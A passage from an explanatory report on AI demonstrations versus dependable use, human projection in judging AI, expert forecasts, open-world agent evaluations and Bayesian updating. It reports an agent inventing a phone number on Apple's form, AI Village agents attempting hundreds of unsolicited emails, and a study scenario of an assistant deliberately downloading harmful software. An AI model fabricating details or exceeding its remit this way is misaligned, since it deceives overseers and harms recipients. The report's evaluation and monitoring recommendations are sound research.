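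In the third phase, in 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Luna has to make a profit, and its job includes hiring human staff, designing the brand and choosing the goods. Because each phase changed the model and made the job harder, comparing the three doesn't give a clean measure of progress. The lease is still a much better test of dependability than a launch event, because rent is due every month and the shop will have customers and problems that its organisers did not pick.

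### Programming from Devin to Bun

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Devin was an agent that could plan a programming job, write the code and run it. It solved about 14 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, far more than earlier systems. A video showed it doing a paid job from a freelancing site. Carl Brown, a programmer who examined the video a month later, found that Devin had not done what the client asked and that some of the errors it fixed were in code it had written itself.

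Independent users had mixed experiences at best. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave Devin 20 tasks. It succeeded at three and failed at 14, with three inconclusive. They found no pattern they could use to predict which tasks would work, so even the successes were hard to use.

By 2026, AI was taking on whole programs, among them Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser. It also ported Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, which meant rewriting all the code while keeping the program's behaviour the same. Bun already had real users, so the job was closer to ordinary work than writing a compiler nobody needed. It was also unusually well suited to AI, because the old version and its tests showed what the new one had to do. Anthropic has owned Bun since late 2025, so it has an interest in how people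 judge the result. The 11 days cover only the writing of the new version, and people will learn how dependable it is from months of running it.

In February 2026, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a widely used framework for making websites. According to the announcement, the project cost $1,100 and covered 94 per cent of the original's features. Kapoor and colleagues note that later analyses found persistent security weaknesses and showed that the project had relied heavily on tests and tools written by people.

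The best evidence about ordinary programmers comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. An agent can write code in an afternoon, but somebody still has to decide what to build, review it, test it and persuade others to use it. As a hypothetical example, if writing code had been a quarter of the work and AI made it instantaneous, output would rise by only a third. The finding is therefore compatible with AI being very good at writing code.

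Kapoor and colleagues' iPhone app is a small example of the same thing. After their agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, Apple took ten days to approve it.

### Has the delay become shorter?

In software, the time from demonstration to dependable use has probably shortened. Less than a year after Devin failed most of its tasks in a test, METR found that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take skilled people hours, and by 2026 programmers were using such agents every day. Machine translation and self-driving cars never progressed that quickly.

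Much of the difference may come from the work itself. Programmers can often check code automatically and can usually undo a bad change before anyone is hurt, and a new model reaches millions of them on the day of its release. None of this is true of cancer treatment. The short delay in software is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon be dependable in hospitals or on building sites.

Averaging only the demonstrations that have become dependable also makes recent delays look short, even if nothing has changed. A 2024 demonstration that had become dependable by late 2026 must have taken less than three years. Those from 2024 that will take twenty years are not yet in the average, and nobody can yet tell them apart from those that will never work.

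The compiler, the browser and the port of Bun can't establish how long dependable use takes to follow a demonstration, because each is a single success on a task its organisers chose. METR's time horizons are better evidence because they come from giving many models the same tasks, but they only go up to an 80 per cent success rate. For a more convincing study, researchers could list every prominent programming demonstration from 2024, set a standard for dependable use in advance, and count how many met it within two years. They could then repeat the count for demonstrations from 2026.

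## How people's beliefs move after a success or a failure

Most people know AI from a handful of examples, perhaps a chatbot's silly answer or an hour of an AI playing *Pokémon* on Twitch. To judge from these what else AI can do, they need some idea of which tasks are hard for it. In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people draw this idea from their experience of other people, assuming that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for an AI. They call this assumption human projection, and it can lead people to overestimate or underestimate AI, depending on which examples they see.

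### Why an easy mistake seems so damning

Dreyfuss and Raux start from the way people judge each other. In their model, a person has ability *θ*, a task has difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success, *p*(*θ*, *δ*), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests use similar models to estimate how good pupils are at a subject.

In such a model, some results are much more informative than others. Suppose an able pupil solves 98 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80 per cent and 15 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) A teacher who sees one answer from a pupil of unknown ability can compare how likely each kind of pupil was to give it.

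| What the teacher sees | Able pupil | Weak pupil | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | able, by 1.2 to 1 |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | weak, by 10 to 1 |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 15% | able, by 4 to 1 |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 85% | weak, by about 2 to 1 |

Solving an easy problem tells the teacher almost nothing, whereas failing one is very bad news. These are sensible conclusions about a pupil. To judge an AI in the same way, the teacher would have to know which problems are hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people mix what they know about the AI with what they know about humans:

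perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for the AI

The degree of projection, *λ*, ranges from 0 to 1. At *λ* = 1, people judge the AI exactly as they would judge a person, so they would be very impressed by Carlini's compiler and lose faith in the same model if it miscounted the letters in "strawberry". But if the two problems in the table are equally hard for the AI, solving one is no stronger evidence of its ability than solving the other.

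### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict an AI's performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools and measured how many adults got each one wrong. In August 2023, they gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82 per cent of them, while the average person solved 67 per cent. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

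The researchers then showed ten problems each to 911 people, who estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one and earned small bonuses for accuracy. The average estimate was 80 per cent, which was almost exactly right. But participants overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, with estimates ranging from about 90 per cent for the easiest problems to 65 per cent for the hardest.

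Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as those for ChatGPT. Participants judging ChatGPT may therefore have only partly projected human difficulty onto it. They may also just have believed that machines are good at mathematics, since the most optimistic tenth of those judging a person gave estimates with nearly the same slope as those for ChatGPT.

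About 800 participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one more problem and revised their estimate for a different, hard problem. According to the researchers' figures, seeing it solve a very hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve a very easy one. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. Difficulty mattered more after successes than after failures. This may not be true in general, because every participant was making an estimate for a hard problem, and people may see a failure on an easy problem as less relevant to a hard one.

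ChatGPT 3.5 is very old by the standards of 2026, so the experiment is poor evidence about which tasks are hard for AI now. It remains much more useful as evidence about people. Dreyfuss and Raux avoid calling projection an error. Someone who knows little about AI needs a starting assumption, and learning about each task separately would take much longer. How hard a task is for people is also sometimes a good guide to how hard it is for AI. In METR's tests, mostly of software work, models succeed less often on tasks that take skilled people longer.

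### Morgan and the black box

If people infer a single level of ability, they should find it hard to use an AI for some tasks and not for others. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a manager who projects fully, and who can give easy and hard tasks either to people or to an AI, ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing. When the AI does better than people on the hard tasks, the manager concludes that it is more able and must also be better at the easy ones. When it does worse, the manager stops using it and so never sees results that might correct the mistake. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) mentions earlier research that found a similar tendency among users to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something.

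The researchers tested the prediction on 117 people with two sets of problems. People solved 78 per cent of the grade-school problems and 23 per cent of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the high-school problems. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw each result. They then chose who would do a final batch of ten problems of each kind.

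Half of the participants dealt with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The others dealt with a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34 per cent gave both kinds of problem to the AI, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. Fewer people made the best choice with Morgan (55 per cent) than with the black box (73 per cent).

The groups were small, so 34 and 15 per cent were only 20 and 9 people. An earlier sample of about 300 also over-used the AI less when it was a black box. But participants in that sample were no more likely to make the best choice, apparently because many misjudged which problems people found harder. The second sample saw labels marking which problems were grade-school level. Over-using the AI lost participants only about one correct answer in ten grade-school problems, which is easy to miss when results vary by chance.

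Still, the experiment is a reason to be careful with demonstrations that give an AI a name and a friendly voice. The audience may like it better and also judge it more like a person, which is the mistake Brooks warned about. Trying the AI out doesn't always correct this. After 60 problems with feedback, about a quarter of the black-box group still didn't make the best choice. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that what people gain from an uneven AI depends both on how good it is on average and on whether they can find out where it is reliable.

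### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org. Dewey responds to a parent's question by selecting from a library of answers that people have checked, so when it goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy may get advice on where in the car to install the seat, or on brands of baby food.

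The researchers found pairs of real exchanges whose answers parents had rated equally useless. One answer in each pair reflected a misunderstanding of the question that a reasonable person would be more likely to have. They then showed 905 current or expectant parents three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. About half of the participants saw understandable misunderstandings, and the rest saw strange ones.

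At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles. Forty-nine per cent chose Dewey after the understandable mistakes, compared with 39 per cent after the strange ones. Trust in Dewey fell in both groups, but the drop was 75 per cent larger after the strange mistakes. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the group that saw understandable mistakes used the chatbot, compared with 1.3 per cent of the other group. This difference is in the same direction, but it is based on only about 15 users in the first group and 6 in the second.

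According to Dreyfuss and Raux, a strange answer was weak evidence about Dewey's quality, because its software measures the similarity of two texts differently than a person does. Most of its answers were very useful. The participants' reaction was also unfortunate because an answer that is only slightly off the point may do more harm than an obviously irrelevant one, since it is easier to mistake for a good answer. A parent will notice at once that advice on baby food doesn't answer a question about car seats.

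### An experiment that expected the same effect

Anthis, Cha and colleagues also predicted that mistakes on easy tasks would put people off more than mistakes on hard ones (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026). They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, which ranged from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a branch. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong. Some participants saw the mistakes on the simplest diagrams, and others saw them on the most complex.

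Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and got to use the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the mistakes were on easy or hard diagrams made almost no difference. People bid 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 after mistakes on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a gap of five cents, so a large effect is unlikely in this setting. But in a questionnaire about AI in general, mistakes on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations slightly more than mistakes on hard ones.

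The two teams may have got different results because their participants saw different amounts of evidence. The people judging ChatGPT saw its result on one problem before revising their estimate, while the bidders saw ten diagrams and then a summary. Someone who has watched a tool do ten similar jobs has less need to guess what it can do from what people find hard. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a strange pattern of ability if they can see it clearly. They give the example of a calculator, which is far better than any person at arithmetic and useless at conversation, yet people readily rely on it. If they are right, projection should be strongest among people who have seen only one clip or screenshot.

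The participants also seem to have reacted too little to the number of mistakes. If they had expected the tool to do as well for them as it had in the examples, the chance would have been worth 45 cents after one mistake and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Their bids fell by only 6 cents. Perhaps they doubted their own ability to write good instructions for the tool.

### Carrying a belief from one task to another

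A demonstration changes people's view of AI in general only if they think it is relevant to other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied when people make this connection. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects including law, literature and mathematics.

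For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. The researchers had to train a small language model to pick out pairs likely to change somebody's mind, so their collection contains far more changes of mind than a random one would. People may expect an AI that can answer college physics questions to manage elementary mathematics, but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature. Dreyfuss and Raux think this fits their own model, because people see mathematics and physics as closely related.

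On this evidence, many people who watched Claude go round in circles in Mt. Moon probably drew no conclusion about its ability to write a contract. When people do generalise, they can make more mistakes with a more capable model. Vafa's team imagines one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and then rely on it for single-variable problems, which it gets wrong. The user of the first model keeps to arithmetic and gets correct answers.

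Vafa and colleagues estimated which questions people would give to models of different sizes after a short interaction. When mistakes mattered a lot, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse on those questions than smaller ones, because people had become overconfident in the larger models. GPT-4 is old now, and the researchers predicted people's choices rather than observing them at work. But an impressive demonstration could well have the same effect, by persuading people to use a model for jobs it can't do.

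### Blaming one AI for another's mistake

People seem readier to extend a bad opinion from one AI to another than from one person to another. In 13 experiments reported in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), 3,724 participants learned about a mistake by an algorithm or by a person, for example in allocating government benefits. An algorithm's mistake lowered participants' opinion of a different algorithm more than a person's mistake lowered their opinion of a different person. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to see the members of groups they don't belong to as alike. They point out that government agencies build their algorithms separately or buy them from different companies, so the systems are probably not very similar.

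*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four experiments. Participants seemed to think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. This is partly true of language models, but a company can train the next version to avoid the mistake.

One AI's bad behaviour can lower people's opinion of other AIs, just as its incompetence can. In one experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, who deliberately downloaded harmful software as an excuse for falling behind with work. This lowered their moral opinion of assistants in general by about the same amount in both cases. In a second experiment, the assistant had a name, and participants judged all AIs or all humans instead of assistants. The AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion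 of AIs in general, but the person's misconduct didn't lower their opinion of humans in general. Because the second experiment both named the assistant and widened the group being judged, we can't tell which change made the difference.

Treating AIs as alike is sometimes reasonable. Leading chatbots have similar designs and learn from much of the same text, and the first four asked the car-wash question all gave the same wrong answer. So one chatbot's mistake is some evidence about the others, though it is weaker evidence about a model released a year later.

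All three teams studied failures or misconduct, so their experiments can't show whether an AI's success improves people's opinion of other AIs to the same extent.

### Expert opinion before and after ChatGPT

Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to tell why opinions change. In summer 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060, a date that had moved by only one year since 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that when Grace's team repeated the survey in autumn 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the date was 2047.

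ChatGPT may well have contributed to the 13-year shift, but the two surveys can't isolate its effect. GPT-4, a much better model, also came out between them, and AI was suddenly in the news every day. Grace's team invited researchers from more conferences the second time, so the samples differed. And there was no comparison group, since all AI researchers had heard of ChatGPT.

The dates also depend heavily on the question's wording. When the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, rather than every task, the combined forecast was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the answers were 69 years apart, about five times the shift between surveys, so the exact number of years is not very informative.

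### Forecasts that moved later while scores rose

On Metaculus, a website where people publish and revise forecasts, predictions later moved the other way. In early 2025, the median forecast for the first "general AI system" was about 2031. By July 2026, it was October 2032. Models improved on nearly every major benchmark over the same period, which at first sight should have brought the date closer.

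Most of the movement could come from the passing of time. The date moved back by roughly a year and a half, and about a year and a half had gone by, so forecasters still expected to wait around six years. Good results also change a forecast only if they are better than expected, and people who expected AI by 2031 must already have expected scores to rise quickly. Metaculus also has a demanding definition of a general AI system, which includes being able to assemble a complicated model car. An AI system can get much better at mathematics without getting any better at that.

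Forecasters can also underestimate AI progress. Kestin and Soares noted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) that AI had reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than Metaculus forecasters had predicted in 2021.

*Pokémon* should be a clearer test of forecasters, because everybody can see when a model has finished the game. Hershey's early hope that a slightly better Claude might beat it now looks too optimistic, but he said this in an interview and gave no date. Measuring how failures in the caves changed people's minds would have required dated forecasts from the same people before and after each new version.

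Even a sharp change in beliefs right after a demonstration would not prove that the demonstration caused it. Companies usually demonstrate a model when they release it, so benchmark scores, reviews and the chance to try it arrive in the same week, and any of these could have changed people's minds. Growing excitement can also come first and lead companies to put on more demonstrations and journalists to cover them.

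### Experiments on what people see

The cleanest way to measure a demonstration's effect would be to show it to a random half of a group, show the other half something unrelated, and ask everyone how fast they think AI is progressing. The experiments with Morgan, Dewey and the diagrams did assign participants at random, but they measured confidence in a single system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested how different messages about language models affected participants' answers about 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Presenting the models as companions changed the answers, but none of these studies measured beliefs about the pace of progress.

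In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard before and after Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimated probability of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5 per cent to 56.9 per cent. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

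The shift was too one-sided to be chance, but there was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel pressure to give one. The event also tested a talk about risk, not a demonstration of an AI doing something. How people responded depended a lot on what they already knew, which is probably the most interesting result for demonstrations. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Demonstrations might likewise affect newcomers most, but this is a guess from one small audience.

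### Progress that most users never see

In January 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Time* that AI progress was increasingly invisible to the public. Models were improving fast at advanced mathematics, science and programming, but few people ask chatbots about these subjects. Someone who wants help with an email may notice no difference, because last year's model already wrote good emails.

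In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people can always tell whether the AI has succeeded. In practice, few people can check a research-level proof, though anyone can count the r's in "strawberry". Ordinary users therefore see many successes and a few failures on easy tasks, but mostly hear about hard successes from companies, whose claims they have good reason to discount. Human projection, the tendency to judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people, makes this problem worse because easy successes then teach users little and easy failures seem damning.

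Users often can't see an AI's failures on hard tasks. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident. Someone who asks a legal question and gets a polished wrong answer may be impressed. The paper also describes a 2015 study in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had watched it do better than a human forecaster. Whether people overrate or underrate an AI may therefore depend on whether they notice its mistakes.

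The argument is also convenient for companies, which can tell disappointed customers that a new model may have improved in ways they don't need. Lovely's argument is more convincing as an explanation of why the public might miss a real advance than as evidence that there has been one. It also helps explain why a children's game made such a popular demonstration. Anyone watching the stream could see whether Claude had got out of the cave, whereas very few people can tell whether a model's proof is correct.

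## How an observer who has not taken a side can weigh a demonstration

Kapoor and colleagues, who disagree among themselves about where AI is heading, think a single well-documented run is weak evidence of how an AI system usually performs, but a useful early warning of what AI can do under good conditions and may soon do routinely. This is a more modest reading than that of optimists and sceptics, who both tend to treat a demonstration as a verdict on AI.

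A single attempt is weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. By the usual statistical standard, one success rules out only success rates below 5 per cent, and one failure rules out only rates above 95 per cent. One success is still a useful warning even if the success rate is low, because a spammer or hacker who can make a hundred attempts may need only one to work.

### Long tasks that researchers judge by reading

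Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for tests that have most of these features:

- The agent deals with real websites, customers or services.
- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
- There are only one or a few tasks, so researchers can examine each closely.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
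- Researchers judge the run mainly by reading the log, which is the record of what the agent did.

No single feature is decisive. Hershey's Pokémon stream and Carlini's compiler both count, although the agents worked in closed environments.

Letting people step in can make a test of an AI agent fairer. Many websites use CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to keep programs out. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, nobody has time to solve these puzzles for the agent, so it gets no credit for a task even if it could have done everything else, and the benchmark can underestimate AI as a result. In a single long run, a person can solve the puzzle and record that they did.

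The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the method. Other people can't easily repeat a run, partly because the internet changes and next year's agent may find a solution online. Judging the result can take an expert several days, and a log can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers will miss things. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent did.

With so few runs, luck can matter more than the difference between two agents, so Kapoor and colleagues advise against using these tests to rank models. For researchers who can afford more runs, the team recommends reporting how often the agent succeeds for a given amount of money.

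### An app in the App Store

In the researchers' first test of this kind, an agent took an iPhone app through Apple's review. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that anyone can use. They kept the app simple, a guide to breathing exercises, because they were more interested in the paperwork. The agent had to obtain security certificates, fill in Apple's forms, prepare screenshots and publish a privacy policy on a web page.

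Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers also ran two rehearsals that stopped before contacting Apple. They told the agent that they were testing it and would count any avoidable requests for help.

Building and submitting the app cost about $25 of the $1,000 total. Most of the rest went to checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

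People stepped in five times. Four times, the cause was either one of Apple's rules, such as requiring a human to approve a login, or a crash in the harness. The fifth time was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details the researchers had given it earlier. The agent's other error was to make up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. Nobody stepped in because the researchers found this only when they read the logs. They suspect that telling the agent they were counting its requests for help may have encouraged it to make up the number.

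Apple approved the app despite the false number, a sound switch that does nothing and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. The approval is therefore weak evidence of quality, but much better evidence about the risk of spam. At $25 each, a thousand such apps would cost $25,000, and a spammer could tolerate Apple rejecting half of them. Apple's reviewers also raised no objections, so the test didn't show how the agent would respond to one, which might have been a hard part of the job.

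### Six rules for reporting a run

From this test and ten earlier ones, Kapoor and colleagues drew six recommendations:

1. State which ability the test measures and what would follow from a success.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did.
3. Read the logs closely and publish them.
4. Have something monitor the agent while it works, such as a second agent that reports anything odd.
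5. Rehearse first, to find faults in the setup.
6. Report the cost.

The first rule might have prevented much of the argument over Carlini's compiler, because enthusiasts and critics were using it to answer different questions. According to Kapoor and colleagues, users complained that it could not compile "hello world", traditionally the first program a beginner writes, without extra setup. That is a serious fault in a compiler that people are supposed to use, but it matters much less to someone who wants to know whether agents can work productively for two weeks.

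The fourth rule follows partly from the invented phone number and partly from a worse case in AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Agents there tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

Almost every published open-world evaluation the researchers surveyed lacked a clear aim, a record of human help, public logs or a proper account of costs. Readers can apply the same standard to company announcements. For example, Anthropic's report that Fable 5 finished *FireRed* gave neither the cost nor the number of attempts.

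### Two research papers that the experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder test by several of the same researchers. They gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers that AI researchers, including some of the study's own authors, had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each paper's original authors then graded the agent's answer as if reviewing it for the conference. The agent couldn't have found the answers online or in its training data, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

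One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that researchers control by adjusting the model's internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when changes in the data have made a certain kind of prediction model less accurate. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

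The agents did the engineering well, repairing faults on rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the original authors had started with, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had looked for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

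The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers. The built-in reviewer never accepted a draft, and its criticisms often matched the human graders'. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers were over the conference's page limit.

Two rejections alone are not much evidence, since an agent that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would fail twice in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The logs add a good deal of evidence, because they show that both agents made the same mistakes and fell far short of the pass mark. The team also gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. It made most of the same mistakes, although it managed its money differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. The shared mistakes make it less likely that Claude or OpenClaw caused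 the failures.

An observer still has reasons for caution. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that nothing had worked. The team did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this, and they published the graders' reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

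The headlines overstated the result. The news site Infobae called its report *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista para reemplazar a los científicos en investigación original* (2026), or "A study showed that AI isn't ready to replace scientists in original research". The researchers' own article for general readers has a nearly as sweeping title, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two questions from one field support a narrower conclusion, that in mid-2026 agents with generous budgets could do the engineering for this kind of research but lacked the judgement to turn it into a good paper.

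### How far one result should move an estimate

Weak evidence should still change an opinion a little. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30 per cent, for instance, is the same as odds of 3 to 7. The rule is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In symbols, with *H* for the hypothesis and *E* for the evidence,

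*P*(*H* | *E*) / *P*(not *H* | *E*) = (*P*(*H*) / *P*(not *H*)) × (*P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*))

where *P*(*E* | *H*) means the probability of *E* if *H* is true.

Imagine an observer in early 2025 who is considering the hypothesis that, by the end of 2027, agents will be able to do week-long computer tasks unaided. The observer thinks this is 30 per cent likely. (This number and the others in the example are only illustrations.)

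Claude then gets stuck in Mt. Moon. The observer thinks this had a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is false and 0.6 if it is true, because even a fast-improving technology could easily have had trouble with a maze nearly three years before the deadline. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.8, or three quarters. The odds fall from 3:7 to 9:28, which is a probability of 9 / 37, or 24 per cent.

In May 2026, a later Claude finishes the game. Given that the earlier one got stuck, the observer puts the probability of this at 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise to 27 to 56, a probability of about 33 per cent, compared with 30 per cent when the observer started watching more than a year earlier.

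The table starts from 30 per cent for Mt. Moon and 24 per cent for the later win, and its answers would have been different with other inputs.

| Result | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in Mt. Moon | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 30% to 24% |
| Stuck in Mt. Moon | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 30% to 24% |
| Stuck in Mt. Moon | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 30% to 29% |
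| Stuck in Mt. Moon | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 30% to 5% |
| Finishes the game | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 24% to 33% |
| Finishes the game | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 24% to 25% |
| Finishes the game | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 24% to 49% |

The first two rows give the same answer because only the ratio matters. The observer learns little from a failure, even a very likely one, if it was nearly as likely either way.

For the observer's estimate to fall from 30 per cent to 5 after Mt. Moon, they would have to think Claude had only a one in ten chance of getting stuck if capable agents were on the way. That may be too low, because a model that reads pixel art badly can get lost in a cave and still be good at other work. One in ten might be fair for a person who will soon be able to do a week's work alone, and human projection can lead the observer to use the same figure for an AI.

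An observer weighing the win can ask how likely Claude would be to finish the game even if the hypothesis were false. A helpful harness, walkthroughs in the training data and a year of repeated attempts all raise that probability, so the more of this help Claude had, the less the win should raise the observer's estimate that the hypothesis is true.

An observer's initial estimate also matters. Together, the two results in the main example have a likelihood ratio of 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125. An optimist who began at 80 per cent would end at about 82, and a sceptic who began at 5 would end at about 6. Two people can therefore watch the same stream, agree about what it means, and still disagree about the future almost as much as before.

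### What the opposite result would have meant

If getting stuck in Mt. Moon lowers the estimate, getting through without trouble would have had to raise it. In the example, the probability of getting through is 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Getting through would have raised the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, and so the probability from 30 to 46 per cent.

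These possible changes balance exactly. Before the stream, the observer should have expected Claude to get stuck with a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8, which is 0.74. The average of the two possible later estimates is then

0.74 × 24.3% + 0.26 × 46.2% = 30%

This is true whatever numbers the observer chooses. If the observer expected the estimate to fall on average, they would already have a reason to lower it before watching. The rise would have been larger than the fall (16 points against 6) because the observer thought getting stuck was the more likely outcome.

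The rule exposes a common inconsistency on both sides. Some sceptics treat Claude's days in the cave as evidence that AI is limited, but say that finishing a children's game would prove nothing. The failure should lower their estimate of AI's abilities only if a success could have raised it. Some optimists are impressed by every success and blame every failure on a poor harness or poor vision. They might be right about a particular failure, but if no failure could lower their estimate, no success should raise it.

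### Thirty attempts and one success

So far, the calculation has assumed that the observer sees a result whichever way it turns out. With a promotional video, this is rarely true. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

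| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

A genuine success can be almost no evidence of reliability when a company chooses which attempts to show. Suppose an observer knows that an agent succeeds either 80 per cent of the time or only 5 per cent, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is the reliable kind. If the agent succeeds at a single attempt announced in advance, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.05, or 16, and the observer's estimate rises to 87 per cent. If the company instead made 30 attempts and would have shown any success, a reliable agent was practically certain to produce a video and an unreliable one had a 79 per cent chance. The ratio is then about 1.3, and the estimate rises only to 35 per cent, even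 if the video is identical.

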